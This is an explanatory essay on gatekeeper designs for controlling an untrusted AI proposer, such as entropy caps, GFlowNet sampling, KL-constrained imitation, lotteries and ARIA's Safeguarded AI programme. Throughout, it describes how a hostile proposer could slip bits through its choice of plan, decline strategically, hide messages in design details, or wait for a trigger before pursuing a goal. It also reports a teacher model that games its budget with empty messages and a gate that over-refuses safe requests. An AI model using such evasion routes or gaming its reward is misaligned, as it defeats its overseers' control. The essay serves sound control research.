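A safety specification alone rarely has a single solution, since many schedules keep every power line within its rating. People can prove that only one plan qualifies when they also define what makes a plan best. Suppose two power stations must supply 100 megawatts between them, and running them at a and b megawatts costs a² + 2b² pounds. The cheapest split is about 66.7 and 33.3, and moving t megawatts from either station to the other adds 3t² pounds, which proves that every other split costs more. Real schedules also switch stations on and off, which can produce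 ties, and showing that no other combination is as cheap may take an enormous search.

Some plans are written differently but have the same effect. If ten jobs can be done in any order with the same result, there are 3,628,800 ways to list them, which gives the proposer about 22 bits of choice. In an online discussion of provable safety, Dalrymple suggested converting such plans to a standard form, for example by sorting the list. If that is too hard, the plan could stay inside the box, and users could ask only questions about it that have the same answer for every equivalent version.

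The proposer can still choose whether to answer or decline, which gives it one bit per decision. If it makes that choice every hour, it has 24 bits a day, while Dalrymple thought that "maybe 2 bits per day is okay". It could also decline when a plan is most needed, such as on the coldest evening of the year.

A bigger problem is that, under a uniqueness requirement, the objective alone determines which approved plan the proposer can submit. If the cheapest schedule that passes the safety check cuts off a hospital, the proposer can certify only that schedule as the cheapest, so an honest proposer would submit the same harmful plan as a hostile one. Uniqueness proofs are therefore a good defence against a proposer with hidden aims, but they don't protect against a specification gap.

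### What a cap on the choice costs

When nobody can prove uniqueness, Ammann falls back on capping the entropy of the choice, which measures how unpredictable it is. The entropy is 0 bits if the proposer always submits the same plan, and 16.6 bits if all 100,000 plans are equally likely. A low cap limits how much information the proposer can send through its choice, but it doesn't prevent harm, because a proposer that always submits the same harmful plan stays within the cap.

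To limit harm, a cap has to apply to how far the proposer's choice departs from a random draw. Dalrymple sketched such a cap, where the randomness comes from a certified source and a proof bounds how far the proposer's behaviour departs from the centre of all correct behaviours. He said he hadn't worked out the details.

The table shows what such a cap could achieve in the grid example. Under a cap of b bits, no plan is more than 2ᵇ times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

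| Cap | Highest possible risk of harm | Best average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits (random draw) | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1 bit | 0.02% | 0.8 |
| 5 bits | 0.3% | 2.3 |
| 10 bits | 10% | 3.4 |
| No cap (16.6 bits) | 100% | 4.4 |

Five bits already give about half of the possible improvement. Another five add much less and multiply the worst-case risk by 32.

These limits hold only if the cap applies to every plan's probability. A cap on the *average* number of bits is far weaker. If the average is capped at one bit, the proposer could draw at random 89% of the time and deliberately submit a harmful plan the other 11%.

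Guaranteeing a tight cap on leaked information may also take a lot of computation. A participant in the discussion with Dalrymple expected the computation to grow as the permitted leak shrinks. A guarantee might then rule out smuggling a gigabyte through a long document without ruling out smuggling a thousand bits.

### Sampling in proportion to a score

Dalrymple hopes training can make the proposer choose at random, using a *generative flow network* (GFlowNet). *GFlowState* (2026) describes this as a network that builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward.

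Suppose three plans pass the gate. Burning gas and using a battery scores 5, burning gas alone scores 3, and importing power scores 2. A maximizer always picks the first. A GFlowNet picks the three plans 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The scores are like 10 units of water flowing through a branching pipe. At the first junction, 8 units go towards gas and 2 towards imports, so the network chooses gas 80% of the time. At the next junction, 5 of the 8 units go towards the battery. If the flow into each junction equals the flow out of it, the network samples exactly in proportion to reward.

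If the proposer samples plans in proportion to their scores, a plan that scores twice the average is twice as likely to be picked as in a uniform random draw. If the 10 harmful grid plans score 1.2 and all the others score 1, the risk of harm rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000. But the typical plan it picks is then hardly better than average, so developers would want to widen the gaps between scores, which would weaken the limit on the proposer's choice. Raising every score to the 50th power would increase the risk to 48%.

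The network also has to learn the right proportions. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, note that the guarantee requires the lowest possible training error across all states or paths, and that it is unclear how well the networks perform with limited training. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets*, found that trained networks tend to pick high-reward objects too rarely, because training covers too few of the paths that lead to them. For a gate, this error happens to make selection milder, but a certificate would need a proven limit on it.

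### Do simpler plans leave less room for harm?

In a comment under the announcement of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple acknowledged that a malicious proposer could hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of a design that it proves safe. He expected enough training with a GFlowNet objective to penalise complicated descriptions and to penalise a proposer for favouring some plans over equally complicated ones. He thought this would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

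Joe Collman, whose replies appear in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, objected that a system can manipulate people by leaving information out, which makes a message simpler. Collman suspected that manipulating people indirectly without adding much complexity is very hard, but that such advanced systems can do many very hard things. More generally, Collman doubted that reducing any one simple quantity always makes a system safer, unless the reduction is so extreme that the system does nothing useful. A penalty on complexity would probably remove helpful surprises along with harmful ones.

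The grid example supports Collman's point about omission. A schedule that ignores the hospital is shorter to describe than one that makes special arrangements for it, so the penalty would favour the harmful schedule.

Dalrymple also suggested penalizing a plan for its effects, measured by how far the futures it produces depart from all the futures in which the goal happens to be met. Suppose the hospital has power in 99% of the futures in which the grid stays up. A plan that keeps the grid up but leaves the hospital only a 10% chance of power departs from this by 5.5 bits, so it incurs a large penalty even though nobody mentioned the hospital. This is an advantage over a complexity penalty, but Collman called it a "two-edged sword" because people also want some unspecified things to become more likely. If a good outcome occurs in only 1% of those futures, a plan that guarantees it departs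 by 6.6 bits and incurs an even larger penalty.

Dalrymple wanted to fund a "sleeper-agents-style" experiment on the GFlowNet idea by the end of 2025. In such experiments, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and then check whether a safety method removes it. Collman thought that the experiment was probably worthwhile, but that a good result would mean only "We haven't yet found a way in which this is unsafe", which is less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. This objection seems right, because the test covers only the behaviour that the researchers thought to plant.

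Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. ARIA's machine-learning project would have been a natural place for it, but ARIA planned to start the main work only at the beginning of 2026 and has since cancelled it.

### Who makes the random draw?

Drawing at random from the approved plans limits an untrusted proposer only if something other than the proposer makes or checks the draw. Nobody can tell from a single plan whether the proposer picked it at random. Checking the frequencies over many plans doesn't help much, because a proposer could pick at random for years and then deliberately choose one plan.

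Suppose a trusted program asks the proposer for 100 approved plans and picks one at random. The proposer still chooses which plans to list, so it can include all 10 harmful ones. The risk of picking a harmful plan is then 10%, a thousand times higher than if the program picked at random from all the plans that pass.

Holding a lottery before the proposer chooses would be safer. Public random numbers could rule out 99 of every 100 possible plans and let the proposer submit any approved plan that remains. About 1,000 of the 100,000 approved plans would be left, with about a 10% chance that at least one is harmful. This limits the risk to 10% however hostile the proposer is. A lottery that keeps 1 plan in 10,000 lowers the limit to 0.1%, but it leaves only about 10 approved plans, which may be very hard to find.

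The proposer must not be able to get a new lottery by declining the result. If each lottery had a 10% chance of producing a harmful option, the proposer would have about an even chance of getting one within seven tries.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Engineers could also require the proposer to act much as trusted people would. This might prevent harms that nobody specified. If human dispatchers never cut off hospitals, a proposer that has to stay close to their behaviour shouldn't cut them off either.

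The usual measure of closeness is the *KL divergence*, the average amount of evidence in a system's actions that it is following one policy and not another. Developers often use it when they train language models with rewards. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximizing reward alone makes a model's range of outputs collapse. With a KL penalty, the best policy is instead

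π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the original model's probability of output x, r(x) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. This is another way of sampling in proportion to a score, but here the score includes how likely the trusted model was to produce that output.

Engineers don't know the exact probabilities of the trusted people's actions, so they train a model to imitate those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the imitator, being unsure, gives it a probability of 1%. A proposer that copies the imitator exactly then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

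Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable theory of how people behave, and halves a theory's initial weight for each extra bit in its description. One theory might be that people always behave as they have so far. Another might be that they behave this way until some event E, then do whatever maximizes a goal U. If E has never happened, both theories fit the data equally well. The theory with the switch therefore keeps about 2^−Δ times the weight of the other, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the switch.

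So a proposer can wait for E and then pursue U almost as well as possible, using roughly Δ bits over its whole lifetime. Δ is small if E and U are simple, because a program that searches for the best action is short. This also gives a reason to doubt that a preference for simple descriptions would rule out a maximizer. More human data barely helps, since there will nearly always be some simple event that hasn't happened yet.

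Cohen and colleagues then ran an experiment with Mixtral, an older open language model. One copy played a teacher, another played a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student replied in a positive tone. The experiment limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, and the program that scored tone gave each one a neutral 0.5. The first few empty messages used much of the teacher's budget. After that, the original model also gave empty messages a high probability, so sending more used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

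A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher this silent. The budget limited the teacher's distance from the imitator, but the teacher had probably moved much further from real people. The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is simple whether or not it earns the most reward.

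It does show that an outside limit on choice can be enforced. An ordinary penalty hadn't worked, because the agent either ignored it after finding a good enough strategy or never learned anything. The researchers instead designed the network so that it couldn't exceed its budget. Engineers could similarly limit an untrusted proposer by having it output probabilities, which trusted code would adjust and then use to draw a plan.

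Cohen and colleagues also propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory assigns to it, judging plausibility by the same rule as Bengio's cautious gate. If three theories give an action 30%, 25% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, a system that stays within a given distance of this imitator is guaranteed to stay within the same distance of the people it imitates.

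No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could hold back a superhuman system, and they aim for results that are "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

### A mild proposer behind a gate

Limits on the proposer work better with a gate than without one. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the plans that dispatchers might write is harmful, and the gate would catch 99% of the harmful ones. A quantilizer that picks at random from the cheapest 1% of these plans can raise the chance of proposing a harmful plan at most 100-fold, to 10%. With the gate, the chance that it proposes a harmful plan and the gate accepts it is at most 0.1%.

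The order of the gate and the quantilizer matters, though. If the gate rejects 99% of the quantilizer's proposals because the cheapest plans tend to break the rules, up to 10% of the accepted ones could still be harmful. It is better to gate the dispatchers' plans first, then pick from the cheapest 1% of those that pass. If 90% of their plans pass, the risk is at most about 1 in 900. This still requires a reliable source of dispatchers' plans, and the silent teacher example shows how much a learned imitation can get wrong.

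A ceiling on performance, such as the cost limit discussed earlier, makes these limits easier to accept. Ammann suggests treating the whole task as a "reach-avoid problem", in which the system has to reach a set of acceptable states without entering a forbidden one. A proposer with hidden aims would still use any choice it had to pursue them, so engineers would also need a lottery or a trusted draw. But if every plan that passes is already good enough, choosing among them at random sacrifices little performance.

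## What has been built, and how much useful work can pass a gate?

Performance also suffers whenever a gate rejects a good plan, and the best way to measure the loss is to run a gate in a real industry, as ARIA originally aimed to do. At the launch of Safeguarded AI, ARIA (2024) promised a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing a grid or optimising clinical trials. The agency backed the programme with £59 million. According to the archive of funding calls on Ammann's programme site, success would depend on "showing that our gatekeeper AI actually works in a safety-critical domain".

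By late 2026 ARIA hadn't announced such a demonstration, and the programme had turned towards verified software.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The original programme had three parts. One would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would develop AI that could use those tools, and the third would test the result in industry. ARIA planned to give a single non-profit organisation £18 million for the AI work, and offered to fund as many as five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals.

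In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the award. In an interview ARIA published that month, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ARIA would probably choose no team, because many of the abilities it wanted to fund would soon be available anyway.

ARIA then cut back the industrial part. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had budgeted £5.4 million for this first phase and £8.4 million for a second. It let the existing projects finish but dropped the second phase, which would have covered physical systems such as power grids.

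ARIA had hoped to show that a gated service could be a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That argument matters most if developers are still deciding whether to release such AI. According to the web page for the programme, which Ammann now directs, rapid progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ("Dual-use" AI can help with both useful and dangerous work.) A gate does not restrict people who can use an equally capable AI without going through it.

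Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann says "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme therefore focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

A call for proposals that month offered £20 million, and ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million. The projects include work on containing AI agents and on protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. Ammann's call divides the work into eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building and proving something, an independent red team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for learning from the attacks and choosing a harder target. The programme ends in late 2027.

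ARIA changed course before it had a complete gate to test, and it did not cite a failed test among its reasons. Its decision therefore provides little evidence about whether gating works, but it does suggest that gates won't soon become the standard way to release powerful AI.

The new projects could still be useful to someone who builds a gate later. ARIA now funds work on containing AI agents, which matters because a gate is worthless if the proposer can hack its way around it. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters in June 2026, Ammann also suggests verifying the proof checkers themselves. The new projects mostly leave out the hardest part of the original plan, a trustworthy model of something as complicated as a national grid.

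### What the application teams produced

SAGEflex, the Oxford energy project, ran from February 2025 to May 2026. Its researchers aimed to build a series of test problems of increasing size, a software platform for training many AI controllers to work together, and a version of the platform that would fit ARIA's gatekeeper. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page lists these aims but no results.

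ARIA has said more about a team that works on drug supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how supply chains operate, and identified the applications that looked most promising. It is now working with companies to build and test them, but it does not yet have a gate with plans going through it. A world model needs this kind of groundwork, and the number of interviews gives some idea of how much is needed for one industry.

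ARIA also named clinical trials and telecommunications as possible domains. No team in any of these fields appears to have published a figure for how much worse an AI performs when it has to pass a gate. This isn't surprising, because the first phase was only meant to be preparatory, but evidence on the loss in performance has to come from elsewhere.

### What a cautious gate costs

Gates have prevented little useful work in small simulated worlds. The shielded agents of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues lost little reward in most of their grid worlds, and the gate that Mehmood and colleagues tested let four simulated aircraft stay closer to their intended routes than the backup system alone did. Both groups could describe their simulations almost completely.

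In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested a gate on a more realistic system, a simulated local power grid with 26 solar installations. The operator's AI agent, or some other proposer, asks to let some of the installations export more power. The gate approves the request if it predicts that the voltage will stay within limits, and otherwise passes it to a human. It withheld approval from 22% of the safe requests.

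The 22% refusal rate applies to safe requests that Xia deliberately chose to bring the voltage within 1% of the limit. If only one request in ten came that close in ordinary operation, and the gate approved all the others, it would refuse about 2% of safe requests. But a maximizer that gains from exporting more power has a reason to bring nearly every request close to the limit, which would push the rate back towards 22%. The share of good plans that a gate refuses therefore depends on the proposer, as does the share of harmful plans it accepts.

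The human reviewers also have to keep up with the refusals. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are unsafe. The gate stops all 100, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each refusal.

| Share of safe requests refused | Refusals a day | Share of refusals that are unsafe | Reviewing time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 199 | 50% | 17 hours |
| 5% | 595 | 17% | 50 hours |
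| 22% | 2,278 | 4% | 190 hours |

In the last row, the operator needs about 24 people working eight-hour days, and 96% of the refused requests they review are safe. These reviewers may well start approving requests without checking them properly. If they did that with one refusal in twenty, about five unsafe requests that the gate had refused would run every day. Making a gate more cautious can make the whole system less safe if people can overrule it.

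Often a backup controller takes over instead of a person. Suppose an AI's schedules save £10,000 an hour compared with the backup, and that each hour in which the gate refuses a schedule also costs £2,000, perhaps because a reserve power station has to start up. If the gate refuses a fraction r of the schedules, the average saving per hour is

10,000 × (1 − r) − 2,000 × r

At r = 0.22, this is £7,360, so the operator keeps almost three quarters of the benefit. The AI remains worth using until the gate rejects five out of every six schedules.

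Now suppose that each refusal stops a production line and costs £200,000. The AI is worth using only if the gate refuses fewer than about 1 in 21 schedules. The cost of the fallback can matter much more than the refusal rate. This is one reason a grid controller with a cheap backup is a good candidate for a gate.

A refusal can also do harm. If a gate rejects a good plan for delivering medicines and the old plan is slower, some patients will wait longer. A specification that compares outcomes with what would happen if the AI did nothing wouldn't count this delay against the gate, because the patients would have waited anyway.

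The proposer could try again after a refusal. If the gate refused 22% of safe plans at random, the chance of it refusing three in a row would be about 1%. In practice the refusals would often have the same cause, so retrying would help less. Retrying also gives a harmful plan more chances to get through, and a controller that has to act within milliseconds may not have time for another attempt.

### Does a gate suit only closed domains?

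Hatfield-Dodds doubts that gates will ever do much useful work. In a comment on Ammann's defence of guaranteed safe AI, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware", a product announced but never delivered, and said it suits only closed, well-understood domains. It would take a demonstration, rather than more papers, to change Hatfield-Dodds's mind. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the 2024 paper was less than a year old and the projects ARIA was funding would test the agenda.

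Those tests haven't settled the matter. Hatfield-Dodds can fairly point out that the demonstration still hasn't appeared, but ARIA cancelled the second phase before a gate could succeed or fail.

ARIA's choice of cybersecurity fits Hatfield-Dodds's description quite well. In the call for proposals, Ammann argues that "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a machine, have a limited number of ways in, all of which engineers can in principle describe. The category excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or interfere with the hardware. By the call's estimate, pure cyber accounts for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the damage comes from outside the part that proofs can cover, even though ARIA picked this domain because it is unusually closed.

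Gates outside such domains tend to offer weaker assurances. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for AI agents that change cloud computing systems. The gate's software strictly enforces the procedure for approving a change, but the judgement that a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

Hatfield-Dodds has another objection that a successful demonstration wouldn't remove. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doubts that it can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. People will keep using machine learning for those jobs, and someone will still have to deal with the risks.

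A gate partly addresses this, because the proposer can be a neural network of any size if the certificate doesn't depend on the network's weights, as in the earlier grid example. But the gate can approve only what someone has specified and modeled, so it still couldn't handle jobs like writing a good essay or comforting a friend.

Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, but argues that many narrow uses add up. This is economically plausible. The goal in the 2026 thesis is to find applications that could each be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so ten of them would be worth billions.

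The argument works less well for safety. Suppose gated systems do 30% of the work that people give to powerful AI. A perfect gate would remove the risk from that 30% and leave the other 70% unchanged. It would probably remove less than 30% of the total risk, because grid operators and drug companies would choose the gated system, while someone who wanted help with a weapon would choose an ungated one. ARIA came close to conceding this when it explained why it dropped the second phase.

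Omohundro's approved list for DNA synthesis machines avoids the problem by putting the gate on the dangerous equipment. If every machine rejects unapproved sequences, it doesn't matter which AI designed a sequence or whether that AI was behind a gate. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replies that the machine only has to check a proof or consult the list, which requires no microbiology.

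Both seem to be right. Checking a proof would be easy, but most new sequences would have no proof to check, so a laboratory that uses AI to design vaccines would have to wait for approval of every design. That delay may be acceptable for DNA, where a single mistake could start an epidemic, but few other kinds of work are as dangerous and pass through as few machines.

In the discussion under Ammann's essay, one participant said that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. Another replied that any plan to use a powerful AI safely could fail if someone stole a copy and used it for something else. That is a good reason to fund security work, but it doesn't show that the work would make a grid plan safer. A perfectly secure controller can still carry out a plan that cuts off a hospital.

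### How much do cheaper proofs help?

The effort needed to write proofs has changed more than anything else since ARIA launched the programme. According to Ammann's call, proving the seL4 operating system kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The CompCert compiler took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are ideal for this work because a proof checker rejects any nonsense they write. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications in which ordinary language models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The verification company Theorem reported in *lf-lean* that its system for translating verified work from one proof language to another was 350 times as fast as verifying it by hand.

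Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reported that the proofs came to 180 million lines. That averages about 1.5 million lines per library, some fifteen times the length of the whole CompCert proof. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, and proving a few security properties is a much smaller task than proving that a compiler translates every program correctly. Still, work like this used to take experts years, and few projects could afford it.

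How much work AI can save by speeding up proofs depends on how much of the work of building a gate is proof. Suppose a verified program takes ten person-years, nine and a half for the proof and half a year for the specification. If AI makes the proof 350 times as fast, the total falls to about half a person-year, a 19-fold reduction. Suppose a grid controller also takes ten person-years, but four of them go on the world model and the specification. The same speed-up reduces the total only to about four person-years, and even instant proofs couldn't reduce it by more than a factor of two and a half.

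AI can help with those four years too, by drafting equations or extracting data from reports. But Kleppmann's argument doesn't apply here, because nothing automatically rejects a bad world model. A proof checker catches an invented proof step within seconds, but if a language model invents a figure for how far demand can swing on a cold evening, the proof still goes through and the error stays in the world model until someone compares it with measurements. AI also can't speed up the collection of the winter's worth of data an operator may need to set that figure.

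Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, see the same shift in software in *The proof is in the spec*. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 turn a body of code into formal models. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. They call this good news but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the assumptions. Ammann agrees in the letter that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

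If proofs become easier to produce, gates could also reject fewer safe plans. In the earlier example, the checker rejected a grid controller that may have been harmless. A more detailed proof could have gotten it approved, and AI may soon make such proofs routine. But if the gate rejects a plan because the world model allows for swings in demand that never happen, better proofs won't get the plan approved. The operator has to measure demand more closely, or install a battery to limit the swings.
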